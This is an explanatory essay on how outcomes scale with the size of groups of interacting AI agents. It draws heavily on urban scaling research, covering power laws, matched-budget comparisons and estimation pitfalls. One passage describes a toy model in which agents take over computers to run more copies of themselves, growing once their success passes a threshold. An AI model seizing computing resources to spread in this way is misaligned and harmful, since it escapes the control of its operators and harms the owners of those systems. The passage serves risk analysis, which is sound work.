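# Do harms and benefits grow faster than the number of interacting AI agents?

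## What does it mean for harms or benefits to grow faster than the number of agents?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents can exchange messages, and developers now run them in groups that divide a task, share notes and check one another's work. We can count the theorems a group proves, the bugs it introduces and the rules it breaks. Suppose ten agents introduce 5 bugs in a day. If a hundred agents introduce 50, the rate per agent is the same. If they introduce 200, each agent introduces four times as many bugs on average, even though the agents themselves haven't changed.

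The question comes from research on cities, where wages, patents and some crimes grow faster than population. The usual explanation is that people in larger cities interact more. AI agents also interact, and groups of them have recently become large. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a mathematical proof by about 10,000 agents running at once, and Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes a run with 1,000. But Crawley and Tanaka (2026) point out in *Ecology of AI Agents* that OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks only go up to 16 agents. Judging a group of 10,000 from such results requires extrapolating, and the answer depends heavily on how we assume results change with group size.

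### Agents, groups and links

Group size, written N, is the number of agents that can affect one another, directly or through others. A thousand agents that share no messages or files therefore count as a thousand groups of one. Agents often start helpers of their own, which makes counting harder. Crawley and Tanaka count active AI systems, not machines or processes, and treat a controller and its internal helpers as one unit when they act as one system. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained teams in which a lead agent hires up to eight specialists. When they measured growth, they counted the specialists but not the lead, which can change the measured rate considerably.

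A group's topology is the pattern of who can communicate with whom. Its degree, k, is the average number of other agents with which each agent exchanges messages. In a ring, each agent has two neighbours, so k is 2 however large the ring gets. In a star, a single hub exchanges messages with every other agent. A star of 1,000 agents has 999 links. The hub has 999 contacts and every other agent has one, so k is just under 2. A tree of 1,000 agents has the same number of links and the same k, but can spread the load over several managers. If all 1,000 agents communicate with each other, k is N − 1, or 999.

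Degree therefore doesn't fully describe a network. The ring and the star of 1,000 agents have almost the same k, but a false statement can reach every agent in one step from the hub of the star and needs 500 steps to reach the far side of the ring. Agents can also communicate through shared storage. Martin's 1,000 agents were one lead and 999 helpers, which looks like a star, but all of them could also read and write notes in one database. Agents also don't use every link open to them. In the teams that Zarov and colleagues trained, each specialist gained about one contact for every three teammates added, when full connection would have given it three.

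### The power law

The standard way to describe growth with size is a power law:

Y = cN^β

Y is a total for the whole group, such as the number of bugs in a day. The constant c sets the level, and the scaling exponent β sets how fast the total grows. Growth is superlinear when β is above 1, linear when β equals 1 and sublinear when β is below 1.

Dividing the total, cN^β, by N gives the amount per agent, cN^(β−1), which rises with N only if β is above 1. One more agent adds approximately βcN^(β−1) to the total, which is β times the average. This is the marginal amount. When growth is superlinear, a new agent adds more than the average, partly because its arrival increases what the others contribute.

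The table shows a group growing from 10 agents to 1,000. Zarov and colleagues found an exponent of 0.41 for lines of code, and 1.15 is typical of wages and patents in cities. The exponent would be roughly 2 if every pair of agents produced a fixed amount.

| β | Total multiplies by | Amount per agent | Marginal amount, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | about 6.6 | falls to about one fifteenth | 0.41 |
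| 1 | 100 | stays the same | 1 |
| 1.15 | about 200 | doubles | 1.15 |
| 2 | 10,000 | rises 100-fold | 2 |

A harm can grow more slowly than the number of agents and still become more common overall. With β = 0.41, a hundredfold increase in agents makes a harm rarer per agent but 6.6 times as common overall, and a victim outside the group may care only about the overall figure. Superlinear growth can also be modest. With an exponent of 1.15, each doubling of the group raises the amount per agent by about 11 per cent.

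The exponent also doesn't show how large a harm or benefit is. A superlinear harm with a tiny c can stay negligible at any group size developers are likely to reach. When a harm and a benefit both follow power laws, their ratio does too, and its exponent is the difference between theirs. Suppose the exponents are 1.3 for the harm and 1 for the benefit, and the harm equals 1 per cent of the value of the group's work at 10 agents. At 1,000 agents, it would equal about 4 per cent. Whether that is acceptable depends on the starting level as much as on the exponent.

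### Size, links and computation

"More agents" often means three separate changes: a larger number of agents (N), more links per agent, and more computation. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run shows how much these measures can differ. It involved 10,000 agents, 2.7 million messages, and about 130 billion output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes), according to OpenAI figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

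An experimenter can in principle change one of these while holding the others fixed. A ring can grow while k stays at 2, a group of fixed size can gain links, or a fixed total of tokens can be divided among more agents. These quantities seldom change separately in ordinary deployments, because a new agent normally comes with its own token budget and the others use part of theirs to read what it writes. Zarov and colleagues found that teams with a budget of eight specialists produced four to eight times as many output tokens as a single agent on 11 of 12 benchmarks. On long tasks, coordination took 12 per cent of working time with one specialist and 30 per cent with eight.

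Computation can even grow faster than the group. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out the cost of a debate in which every agent answers a question, reads the answers of all the others and then answers again. If one independent answer is the unit of cost, a debate among N agents over T rounds costs

NT + (T − 1)N(N − 1)s

where s is the fraction of an independent answer's tokens that the model writes, the rest being the prompt that it reads. With two rounds and s = 0.5, five agents cost as much as 20 independent answers, and fifty agents as much as 1,325. Ten times the agents need 66 times the computation. If the larger debate did better, it would be hard to say whether the conversation had helped or only the spending.

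A matched-budget comparison addresses this problem by giving the same total computation to a group and to either a single agent or a set of agents that never communicate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi splits the apparent gain of a group over one quick answer into two parts. The compute effect is what the best non-communicating method gains from the larger budget, and the coordination effect is whatever the group achieves beyond that. His worked example uses debate experiments by Choi and colleagues (2025) on 14 pairs of model and benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a simple majority vote over the five agents' first answers, given before any of them had read the others, 74.7 per cent. The debate beat the single answer, but the coordination effect was negative because the vote did better than the debate and used less computation.

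Other comparisons have found similar results, at least for problems with a definite answer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents matched or beat groups with the same budget of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts. Zarov and colleagues made a single agent keep working until it had written as many tokens as a team of eight specialists. On the benchmarks where the team had outperformed the single agent, the extra tokens alone closed about four fifths of the gap. Eight agents working separately, with a further step to pick the best answer, came within a point of the team's score on average.

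These results depend on which resource the experimenter matches. The same team finished in about a third of the time the lone agent needed, so a comparison with equal deadlines would have favoured the team more. An experiment can show that communication helps only if the separate agents have at least as much of the resource as the group. If the separate agents do just as well with less of it, that is enough to rule the benefit out.

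For harms, the natural baseline is the same number of agents with the same token budget but no communication between them. Some of these agents' errors will coincide because they share a model. Subtracting the baseline's errors from those of the connected group gives an estimate of the errors caused by communication, which helps in deciding whether to restrict links or tokens. For the total harm from a real deployment, the right figure is the total without matched budgets, because larger groups usually use more tokens.

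### Estimating an exponent

Taking logarithms turns the power law into a straight line, log Y = log c + β log N. Researchers therefore measure Y in groups of several sizes, plot Y and N on logarithmic scales and fit a line, whose slope is the estimate of β. For rare harms, many groups will have a count of zero, which has no logarithm. Dropping those groups would bias the result, so it is better to fit the average count at each size.

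Counting errors distort the exponent more when the groups span a narrow range of sizes. Suppose the line passes through just two points, the smallest and largest groups, and the count of harms or benefits in the largest is 20 per cent too high. If the largest group is twice the size of the smallest, the error adds 0.26 to the exponent, more than the gap between 1 and the 1.15 of cities. If it is a hundred times the size, the error adds 0.04.

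Small groups can also distort the fitted exponent. Zarov and colleagues warn that their fit uses the number of specialists, from one to eight, and leaves out the lead. If output were exactly proportional to the size of the whole team, the fit would therefore give an exponent of about 0.73 instead of 1. With 10 to 1,000 specialists, leaving out the lead would barely matter, and the exponent would be near 0.98. For the number of pairs, small groups make the exponent too high. The number of pairs grows approximately as N² in large groups, but between two and eight agents it rises from 1 to 28, which gives an exponent of 2.4.

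Burgess (2018), in *On the scaling of functional spaces, from smart cities to cloud computing*, notes that dependence on N can describe either how cities of different sizes compare or how a single city changes as it grows, and that the two need not agree. The same holds for agents, since a team that starts with 100 members may organise itself differently from a team of 10 that takes on 90 more. If developers give their largest teams the hardest tasks or the newest models, a slope fitted across teams will also include the effects of those differences.

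Even a close fit does not prove that the relation is a power law, because many totals flatten towards a ceiling. For example, a total that follows the curve N/(N + 20) reaches half its ceiling at 20 agents. It rises sixfold between one and eight agents, and a power law with β of about 0.86 matches both ends. From 8 to 1,000 agents, that power law predicts a further 64-fold rise, but the true curve rises only 3.4-fold. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to look for such a ceiling with a small pilot, by estimating how many of the N agents contribute independent evidence and whether that number keeps rising.

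Thresholds cause the opposite mistake. A threshold is a value of size or connection at which behaviour changes abruptly. For example, an error might reach 2 agents in a group of 50 but 120 in a group of 200, because somewhere between those sizes it begins to spread faster than agents correct it. On logarithmic axes, a line through the two points has a slope of about 3. Extending the line to a group of 2,000 gives more than 100,000 affected agents, which is impossible.

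A threshold can also lie beyond every size that anyone has tested. Crawley and Tanaka model agents that try to take over computers in order to run more agents. In one of their examples, a group of 16 succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts, but additions outpace losses only when the success rate exceeds 20 per cent. The success rate rises very slowly with group size and reaches 20 per cent at about 463 members, so the population shrinks below that size and grows above it. Because the rise is smooth, an analyst who fitted a curve to data from small groups could not predict the change without also knowing the rate of losses. The example shows that accurate results from a group of 16 can be a poor guide to what a group of 1,000 would do, although it is a toy model with chosen numbers and does not show that real groups are near such a point.

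### Incidents, agents affected and damage

The same harm can be counted in several ways, and each count can have a different exponent. For example, in a group of agents that keeps a company's accounts, an agent might sometimes enter a wrong figure that others rely on. One could count the wrong entries, the agents that used at least one of them, or the money lost. Suppose a group of 10 makes 5 wrong entries in a month, which mislead 4 agents and cost $1,000, while a group of 1,000 makes 100 wrong entries, which mislead 900 agents and cost $1 million. The exponents are then about 0.65 for wrong entries, 1.18 for agents affected and 1.5 for money lost. One could therefore correctly report that harm grows more slowly than the group, based on the number of wrong entries, or that it grows faster, based on the agents affected or the money lost.

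Unlike the other counts, the number of agents affected can never exceed N. Its exponent may be above 1 while an error is reaching a growing share of the group, but it must fall to 1 or lower once nearly every agent is affected. Incidents can keep growing faster than N because one agent can take part in many of them, and damage can too because it can fall on people and systems outside the group.

Total damage is the number of incidents multiplied by the average damage per incident, so if both follow power laws in the number of agents, their exponents add. For example, if incidents have an exponent of 0.9 and damage per incident has an exponent of 0.4, total damage has an exponent of 1.3. Total damage is also the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because a few very damaging events can make up most of it. A short trial with small groups will usually contain none of these events, even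 if its count of ordinary incidents is accurate.

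## What does research on cities show?

Cities are the best-measured case of interacting populations that differ greatly in size. Much of the research on how their output grows with population goes back to *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), by Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues. They gathered data on wealth, invention, crime, disease and infrastructure in cities in the United States, China and Europe, and fitted the power law Y = cN^β to each measure, where N is now the number of residents.

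They drew city boundaries around labour markets instead of local governments. An American metropolitan area, for example, joins an urban core to the surrounding counties from which many people commute. For each outcome, they took each city's total for one year or a short period and fitted a line on logarithmic axes by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The table gives some of their results. The last column follows from the exponent β, since doubling the population multiplies the amount per head by 2^(β−1).

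| Outcome | Cities | β | 95% interval | Change per head at each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | 331, US, 2001 | 1.27 | 1.25–1.29 | +21% |
| New AIDS cases | 93, US, 2002–03 | 1.23 | 1.18–1.29 | +17% |
| Serious crimes | 287, US, 2003 | 1.16 | 1.11–1.18 | +12% |
| Total wages | 361, US, 2002 | 1.12 | 1.09–1.13 | +9% |
| Housing | 316, US, 1990 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.01 | none |
| Road surface | 29, Germany, 2002 | 0.83 | 0.74–0.92 | −11% |
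| Petrol stations | 318, US, 2001 | 0.77 | 0.74–0.81 | −15% |

Bettencourt and colleagues sorted the outcomes into three classes. Infrastructure has exponents near 0.8, and individual needs such as housing and jobs have exponents near 1. Wealth, invention, crime and disease mostly have exponents between 1.1 and 1.3, which they attributed to social interaction. Exponents differ within this last class, and the confidence intervals for patents and wages don't overlap. If one city has 100 times the population of another, the fitted lines predict 3.5 times as many patents per head in the larger city, but only 1.7 times the wages per head.

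People often misread these exponents. *Universities Scale Like Cities*, for example, takes an exponent of about 1.15 to mean that returns increase by about 15 per cent with every doubling of population. With that exponent, a 1 per cent larger population does mean about 0.15 per cent more per head, but a doubling adds only 11 per cent. A gain of 15 per cent would need an exponent of about 1.20. The error compounds with each doubling, so between a city of 100,000 people and one of 10 million, the mistaken rule multiplies output per head by 2.5, when an exponent of 1.15 only doubles it.

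### Where a city ends

The exponents depend on which places count as one city. Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, defined cities in England and Wales by grouping 8,850 wards, the small areas for which the census publishes figures. They joined neighbouring wards whose population density exceeded a threshold, then added outlying wards that sent enough of their commuters to that city. By varying both thresholds and the minimum size of a city, they produced more than 20,000 different sets of cities.

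At a density threshold of 14 people per hectare, which reproduces the built-up areas visible in satellite images, total income had an exponent of 1.00 (0.99 to 1.02). Road area also had an exponent of 1.00 (0.99 to 1.01), whereas the 2007 paper had found that it grew clearly more slowly than population in Germany. Income stayed close to linear wherever Arcaute and colleagues drew the city boundaries. The exponent for patents was less stable. Patents grew superlinearly among cities of more than 10,000 people, but the exponent was 0.98 (0.84 to 1.13) among those of more than 50,000. Some cities of more than 180,000 people had recorded no patents in a decade, and the most inventive places for their size were university towns and business centres such as Cambridge and Guildford.

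Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn argue in *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) that wrongly drawn city boundaries can hide a real effect. Suppose a city's output grows as its population to the power of 1.15, and a statistical office records two cities of one million people as one city of 2 million, although their residents rarely meet. The merged city has the output per head of a city of one million, about 10 per cent less than expected for a city of 2 million. Such mergers pull the measured exponent towards 1, whether the true exponent is above or below 1. Splitting a real city into districts can bias the measured exponent in either direction, and lowers it if the most populous districts are also the poorest.

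This explains how an exponent of 1 could be an artefact, but it doesn't show that the English exponent is one. Arcaute and colleagues also estimated exponents for metropolitan areas that included every ward sending at least 30 per cent of its commuters to the centre. Those boundaries are close to the kind the defenders recommend, yet the exponent for income was still only 1.01. They suspect that London is the reason. It draws on the whole country, so perhaps no division of England and Wales into separate cities can capture who interacts with whom.

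### Whether the exponent differs from 1

Fitting a least-squares line on logarithmic axes also assumes that cities of all sizes depart from the line by similar percentages. In *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016) applied five models of this scatter, one of them equivalent to the usual method, to 15 data sets, and compared each model with a version in which β was fixed at 1. The results were superlinear for four data sets, sublinear for three, linear for four and inconclusive for four.

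Some exponents depend heavily on the statistical model. For cinema attendance in European cities, the usual method gives 1.46, but a model that lets the scatter vary with city size gives 1.00. For AIDS deaths in Brazil, one model gives 0.61 and another 1.04. The first gives every municipality similar weight, so thousands of small towns largely determine the result. The second gives every person equal weight, so half the weight falls on the 201 municipalities, out of 5,565, where half of all Brazilians live.

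Only three of the 15 data sets were compatible with any of the five models. Leitão and colleagues note that a confidence interval can be taken at face value only if the model behind it holds, which is a reason to distrust the narrow intervals in the 2007 results. They also accept that rejecting these models doesn't refute the power law, because another description of the scatter might fit. Bettencourt and colleagues had taken a similar position in 2013, describing scaling as a property of averages and leaving the deviations for a fuller theory to predict.

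The tests supported the original claim more strongly in some places than in others. The economic output of American cities grew superlinearly under all five models, with exponents from 1.11 to 1.14. Three of the four linear results came from the United Kingdom and used boundaries drawn by Arcaute's group, so they add little independent evidence against superlinear growth elsewhere.

### Size or industry

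Even where output per head rises with population, size may explain little of the variation between cities. Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, reanalysed the output of 366 American metropolitan areas and obtained an exponent of 1.12, in agreement with the 2007 paper. The fitted line accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in total output (on a logarithmic scale). But Shalizi calculated that a line with no size effect would account for 94 per cent, because a city of 5 million people will produce more than a town of 50,000 even if size makes no difference to the individual worker. When he fitted output per head instead, population accounted for 24 per cent of the variance. It predicted a city's output per head to within about 26 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent when assuming the same figure for every city.

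Shalizi also found that a logarithmic curve and a curve with a ceiling fitted about as well as the power law. Bettencourt and colleagues reply that these alternatives fit no better, and that the curves are bound to look similar because city populations span only three or four powers of ten and the exponent is near 1. They prefer the power law on theoretical grounds, because it is the only curve in which doubling a city's population has the same proportional effect at every size. This argument works only if one already accepts that doubling has this effect. The choice of curve makes little difference within the range of existing city sizes, but a large difference when extrapolating beyond it.

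Shalizi then added the shares of four industries to his model: information and communications technology, finance, professional and technical services, and company management. Complete figures existed for 133 cities. This reduced the extra exponent per head from 0.12 to −0.003, with a standard error of 0.028, leaving no detectable effect of city size. His explanation is that highly specialised firms need many customers, so they locate in large centres and serve whole regions. On this account, a large city's high productivity depends partly on smaller cities buying its services, so those cities couldn't all become as productive by growing.

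The defenders regard an explanation by industry mix as redundant. If a large population attracts banks and consultancies, then controlling for those industries removes part of the effect of size itself. Shalizi considers this argument but finds it implausible that extra residents would automatically change what a city specialises in. A regression on a single year's data can't distinguish between these explanations because both would produce the same pattern.

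### Who produces the extra output

Average output per person can rise even if most people's output stays the same. Suppose 1 per cent of a city's residents produce 10 units each and everyone else produces 1, for an average of 1.09. In a city twice as large, the top 1 per cent produce 22 units each and everyone else still produces 1. The average is now 1.21, which is 11 per cent higher and matches an exponent of 1.15.

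*Urban scaling laws arise from within-city inequalities* (Keuschnigg, 2024) presents work that Keuschnigg published with Arvidsson and colleagues in 2023. They used data on individuals in Europe and the United States to study personal contacts, productivity and invention, all of which are very unequally distributed. The extremes of these distributions, and their growth with city size, accounted for 36 to 80 per cent of the scaling effects that earlier researchers had reported. In Leipzig University's *Benefits of big city life only for the elite* (2023), Keuschnigg warns that large cities' extra output depends on "the successful few", who move easily, so policymakers may overestimate how stable it is.

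This finding is consistent with the 2013 definition of scaling as a property of averages, because a total has the same exponent whoever produces it. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that interaction makes everyone more productive, since that gain should appear in the middle of the distribution as well as at the top. If the same finding held for harms, a few members of a group could account for most of a superlinear total, and limiting those few might work better than limiting the group's size.

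### Comparing cities and following them

According to the 2007 paper, the scaling relations predict what a city will on average be like "as it gains or loses population". Bettencourt and colleagues used these relations to build a growth equation in which a city spends its resources first on maintaining its residents and then on adding new ones. If the exponent β is above 1 and resources are sufficient, the population in the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, unless major innovations keep resetting the process.

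But as Burgess noted, a comparison of different cities may not show how any one of them changes as it grows. For example, a city of 100,000 people might produce 10 units per head, while a city of a million produces 14.1 because it has a good harbour. On a log-log plot of total output against population, the line through the two has a slope of 1.15. But if each city's output rises in proportion to its own population, the small city will still produce 10 units per head when it reaches a million people, since growth doesn't give it a harbour.

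*Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) expresses this point as a formula. The exponent across cities equals the average exponent within cities plus two terms. One depends on whether larger cities start from a higher or lower level, and the other on whether they respond more or less strongly to growth. Unless these terms are zero or cancel each other out, the comparison across cities does not show what happens on average when a city grows.

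Scaling across cities can differ greatly from scaling within a city over time. Across 19 cities, built-up area scaled with population with an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7, which suggests that cities become denser as they grow. But when Marquis and Barthelemy followed cities through time, area grew roughly in proportion to population, although the density of some cities changed at a particular point in their history. Depersin and Barthelemy reported in 2018 that traffic delays appeared to follow a power law when data from different cities were pooled, but individual cities followed no common one. For wages in 363 American metropolitan areas between 1969 and 2015, the exponent across cities held steady (it was 1.13 in 2006), while the average exponent within cities was between 4 and 5.

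An exponent of 4 or 5 can't be the effect of size alone. Wages rose across the country during those decades for many reasons, and a calculation that relates a city's wages only to its population credits the whole rise to population. In the simplest case, the exponent within a city is approximately

β + (growth rate of c) / (growth rate of N)

where β is the exponent across cities and c is the constant in the power law, which rises as the whole country grows richer. If c rises by 4 per cent a year and a city's population by 1 per cent, the exponent within the city is 1.13 + 4, or about 5.1. If the population grows by only half a per cent a year, it is 9.1. Bettencourt and colleagues made this argument in a 2020 reply, and held that the two kinds of exponent can agree once the shared trend is removed.

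Some studies that remove the nationwide trend suggest that cities change as they grow in roughly the way comparisons between small and large cities predict. Marquis and Barthelemy describe a study by Ribeiro and colleagues of more than 5,000 Brazilian cities. With the trend removed, the exponents for individual cities' economic output over time clustered around the exponent found by comparing cities, but those for the length of water networks did not. Hong and colleagues compared the same two kinds of exponent for employment and reported an average agreement of about 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. Marquis and Barthelemy object that the agreement appears only after dividing by a nationwide factor. That correction seems right for studying the effect of size, because a rise shared by every city, whether or not its population grows, isn't caused by population growth. But even close agreement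 wouldn't show that a larger population raises wages, because people also move to places where wages are already rising.

The exponent across cities can also change over time. *Evolution of urban scaling* (2018) covers more than 60 indicators in Brazil over ten years. Some exponents for infrastructure and basic services lay outside their expected class but showed hints of moving towards it. A country's exponents may therefore depend on its stage of development, though ten years is too short to be sure.

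### Crime and the links between cities

The 2007 exponent of 1.16 for serious crimes comes from a combined count of several offences. Such a count mainly reflects the most common offences, so the total can grow superlinearly even if murders grow linearly or sublinearly. In the Brazilian data that Leitão and colleagues tested, deaths from external causes, which include killings, suicides and accidents, had exponents between 1.01 and 1.04, and the evidence for any departure from 1 was inconclusive. In *More crime in cities?*, a cross-country study, Oliveira (2020) argues against ranking cities by crimes per head, which makes sense only if crime grows in proportion to population.

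The number of residents also leaves out commuters from other cities, who can commit crimes or be victims of them. In *Larger cities, more commuters, more crime?*, Puttock, Barros and colleagues (2025) examined how this commuting relates to the link between population and crime. They conclude that connections between cities are crucial to how crime scales, and that city-by-city studies of crime risk bias if they ignore these connections. They also cite patent research in which information about links between firms in different cities improved models based on population.

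A link between commuting and crime means that an exponent for crime may reflect a city's connections as well as its size. It doesn't prove that commuters cause crime, since a city that attracts them probably also has busy shopping streets and stations. *Spatial interactions in urban scaling laws* (Altmann, 2020) criticised the standard analyses for treating each city as independent of its neighbours. If connections affect crime, isolating a city would change its crime rate even if its population stayed the same. For a group of AI agents, the corresponding connections are messages and files that arrive from outside the group.

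### What cities suggest about other groups

In American cities, patents and wages rose faster than population, and so did AIDS cases and serious crimes. This suggests that where interaction raises a group's useful output per member, it may also raise some harms per member. We can't infer from this which will rise faster. The exponents in the 2007 table imply that serious crimes per dollar of wages rise by about 3 per cent with each doubling of population, but the intervals overlap, so the true change could be zero. The same exponents imply that serious crimes per patent fall by about 7 per cent with each doubling.

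Research on cities also suggests roughly how large such effects might be. The highest exponent that Bettencourt and colleagues reported in 2007 was 1.34, for employment in private research and development, which means 27 per cent more of these jobs per head with each doubling of population. This is well below the exponent of 2 that would result if every pair of residents produced a fixed amount. Given the results from England and the statistical tests, an exponent of 1 should remain a serious possibility for any outcome that nobody has measured.

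Data on cities provide only a weak prior for groups of agents, and measurements of agents should quickly replace it. Bettencourt and colleagues note that urban data are usually unavailable for places below 1,000 to 10,000 people, so most groups of agents are smaller than the smallest places studied. The urban data also don't establish that adding members to an existing group increases any outcome per member. Researchers have to infer that effect by comparing places with different histories, because they can't double a city's population and hold everything else constant. An experimenter can come much closer to doing so with agents by running the same task with 10 copies of a model and then with 1,000.

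## Why might interaction make outcomes grow faster than the population?

A group of N agents contains N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and 1,000 agents make 499,500. If every pair produced the same amount, the total would grow roughly as N², so β would be about 2. But if each agent keeps the same number of contacts, k, as the group grows, only Nk/2 pairs interact, and the total grows in proportion to N.

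Most groups probably fall between these extremes. If degree grows as N^a, the number of interacting pairs grows as N × N^a, which gives

β = 1 + a

A small rise in the number of contacts per member is therefore enough to produce the exponents found in cities. For β to be 1.15, that number need only double when the group grows a hundredfold.

*Mathematical models to explain the origin of urban scaling laws* (Ribeiro and Rybski, 2021) shows that many explanations of urban growth share the form Y = gNk, where Y is a city's output, N is its population, k is the number of contacts per person, and g is the amount each contact adds. They differ mainly in why k should rise with N. Many assume that g is the same in cities of every size. If k grows as N^a and g falls as N^(−w), output grows as N^(1 + a − w), so more contact raises output per person only if a is larger than w.

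### Networks that gain links as they grow

Degree does rise with size in many networks. In *Graph Evolution*, Leskovec, Kleinberg and Faloutsos (2008) followed 12 networks as they grew. In each one, the number of links grew as a power of the number of members, a pattern they call a densification power law. The exponent, which corresponds to 1 + a here, was 1.11 for actors and their films, 1.12 for email, 1.18 for the networks that make up the internet, and between 1.56 and 1.68 for citations among patents and among physics papers. The email network grew from 6,537 addresses to 35,756 in 18 months, and the average number of contacts rose from 5.8 to 6.9. The typical number of links separating two members also fell as the networks grew.

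These figures come from following single networks over time, which avoids one weakness of comparing different cities. But a network can gain links just by getting older. In the email network, two people who had exchanged messages counted as linked from then on. When Leskovec and colleagues counted only links from the latest two months, the exponent was higher, at 1.21, but they suspected that people were also using email more over that period. Citations are an even weaker guide to interaction, since a paper can cite another without any contact between their authors.

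One explanation for densification is that people belong to groups within larger groups. *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities* (2008), by Arbesman, Kleinberg and Strogatz, applies this idea to cities. In Ribeiro and Rybski's account of the model, people sit at the ends of a tree in which each branch splits into b smaller ones. Each level up the tree multiplies the number of people within reach by b, but divides the chance of contact with each by b^φ. If φ is below 1 and all contacts are equally productive, β = 2 − φ.

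Suppose a company has teams of ten, departments of ten teams and divisions of ten departments. If the chance of contact falls sevenfold with each level, β is about 1.15. If it falls more than tenfold, most contacts stay within the team, and growth becomes linear once the company is large.

### Travel costs and density

*The Origins of Scaling in Cities* (Bettencourt, 2013) derived the exponent from the cost of moving around a city. A resident travelling through the city can meet the people within a narrow strip along the route. The number of people met is the area of that strip multiplied by the population density, N/A, where A is the city's land area. If the average meeting produces the same amount everywhere, output per resident is GN/A, where G is the area of the strip multiplied by the average output of a meeting.

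Bettencourt then assumes that a city stays together only if even its poorest residents can afford to reach any part of it. The cost of crossing the city is proportional to its width, √A. Setting output per resident equal to this cost gives

GN/A = ε√A, so A ∝ N^(2/3)

where ε is the cost of travel per unit of distance. A city with twice the population is then about 26 per cent denser. Total output, GN²/A, grows as N^(4/3), which is faster than in real cities.

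The estimate is too high because people meet in streets and other shared spaces, not on every piece of land. Bettencourt assumes that each new resident adds a length of street equal to the average distance between neighbours, √(A/N). This distance shrinks as N^(−1/6), so the area of the whole street network grows as N × N^(−1/6), or N^(5/6). Replacing land area with street area gives

Y ∝ N²/N^(5/6) = N^(7/6)

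The exponent is about 1.17, so output per resident rises by 12 per cent with each doubling of population. Cheaper travel makes every city more spread out but doesn't change the exponent.

Bettencourt compared these predictions with American data for 2006. The exponent for roads was 0.849 ± 0.038, which agrees with the predicted 5/6. The exponent for economic output was 1.126 ± 0.023, which is close to the predicted 7/6 but below it by more than the margin of error.

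Even a perfect match would not prove that travel costs are the reason. Ribeiro and Rybski note that the model makes rather specific assumptions and treats a city as flat, although tall buildings let people meet in three dimensions. In three dimensions, Bettencourt's general formula gives an exponent of 1.08 instead of 1.17. They also describe a simpler model in which the chance of contact falls with distance. This model can produce an exponent of 1.15 without assuming anything about what residents can afford.

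In Bettencourt's model, harms and benefits also grow with the same exponent because both come from the same meetings. But in the 2007 data, patents grew clearly faster than wages, so the number of meetings can't be the only influence.

### Phone contacts

Schläpfer, Bettencourt and colleagues (2012), in *The scaling of human interactions with city size*, tested whether people in larger cities have more contacts. They used 15 months of records from a mobile phone company in Portugal, covering 1.6 million users, and counted two people as contacts only if each had called the other. Across 140 cities, the total number of contacts rose with population to the power of 1.12 (1.11 to 1.14). Each doubling of population therefore goes with about 9 per cent more contacts per person, not the 12 per cent given in the paper. For landline calls in 24 British cities, the exponent was 1.08 (1.05 to 1.12).

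The result is less certain when cities are defined to include their commuter belts. Portugal has nine of these larger urban zones, and their exponent was 1.05 (1.00 to 1.11). *Wandering in cities* (2015) describes this as compatible with linear growth but notes that nine points are too few to be conclusive. The phone company also served only about a fifth of the population, and its records leave out anyone people met but didn't call.

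Schläpfer and colleagues found that the whole distribution of contacts shifted upwards in larger cities. Most callers there had more contacts, so the higher average was not due only to a few residents who knew a great many people. This is in some tension with Keuschnigg's finding that the extremes account for much of the extra output in large cities. If most people gain contacts but a few produce a disproportionate share of the extra output, the value of a contact must differ greatly between people.

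The chance that two of a person's contacts also knew each other was about 25 per cent in towns and cities of all sizes. People in large cities therefore had larger but equally tight circles of friends compared with people in small towns. When the researchers simulated news passing along these links, it reached 100 people faster in larger cities. Its speed grew with population N approximately as N^0.11 to N^0.15, depending on how they drew the city boundaries.

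### Activities that need several people

Contacts could have a larger effect on activities that require partners. Yang, Papachristos and Abrams (2019), in *Modeling the origin of urban-output scaling laws*, assume that a person can carry out an activity only after finding n suitable partners among u contacts. If each contact has a small chance γ of being suitable, the chance of finding one partner is about γu, and the chance of finding all n is proportional to u^n. Total output is then proportional to N × u^n. If the number of contacts grows as N^a, the exponent is

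β = 1 + na

An activity that people can do alone grows in proportion to population. With the Portuguese figure of a = 0.12, an activity that needs one partner grows as population to the power 1.12, and an activity that needs three partners grows as population to the power 1.36.

The model also explains why contacts should increase with population. In the model, everyone has the same number of encounters over a given period, but in a small town many of these are with people they have already met. In a larger city, fewer encounters are repeats, so each person meets more different people. This effect fades when the population greatly exceeds the number of encounters, because hardly any are then repeats. The resulting curve is steep for small populations and approaches linear growth for very large ones, so a power law fitted to it would give different exponents for different ranges of city size.

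Yang and colleagues tested the model on seven types of crime in American metropolitan areas from 1999 to 2012. They estimated the number of partners from the average number of offenders per incident, both in a national reporting system and in Chicago arrests. The table gives these averages and the exponents for 2002.

| Crime | β | 95% interval | Offenders per incident, national | Offenders per incident, Chicago |
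|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larceny-theft | 0.98 | 0.95–1.02 | 1.29 | 1.12 |
| Rape | 0.98 | 0.92–1.04 | 1.29 | 1.07 |
| Burglary | 1.01 | 0.96–1.05 | 1.41 | 1.35 |
| Aggravated assault | 1.13 | 1.06–1.20 | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Murder | 1.22 | 1.14–1.30 | 1.58 | 1.28 |
| Motor vehicle theft | 1.32 | 1.27–1.38 | 1.36 | 1.49 |
| Robbery | 1.38 | 1.31–1.45 | 1.74 | 1.41 |

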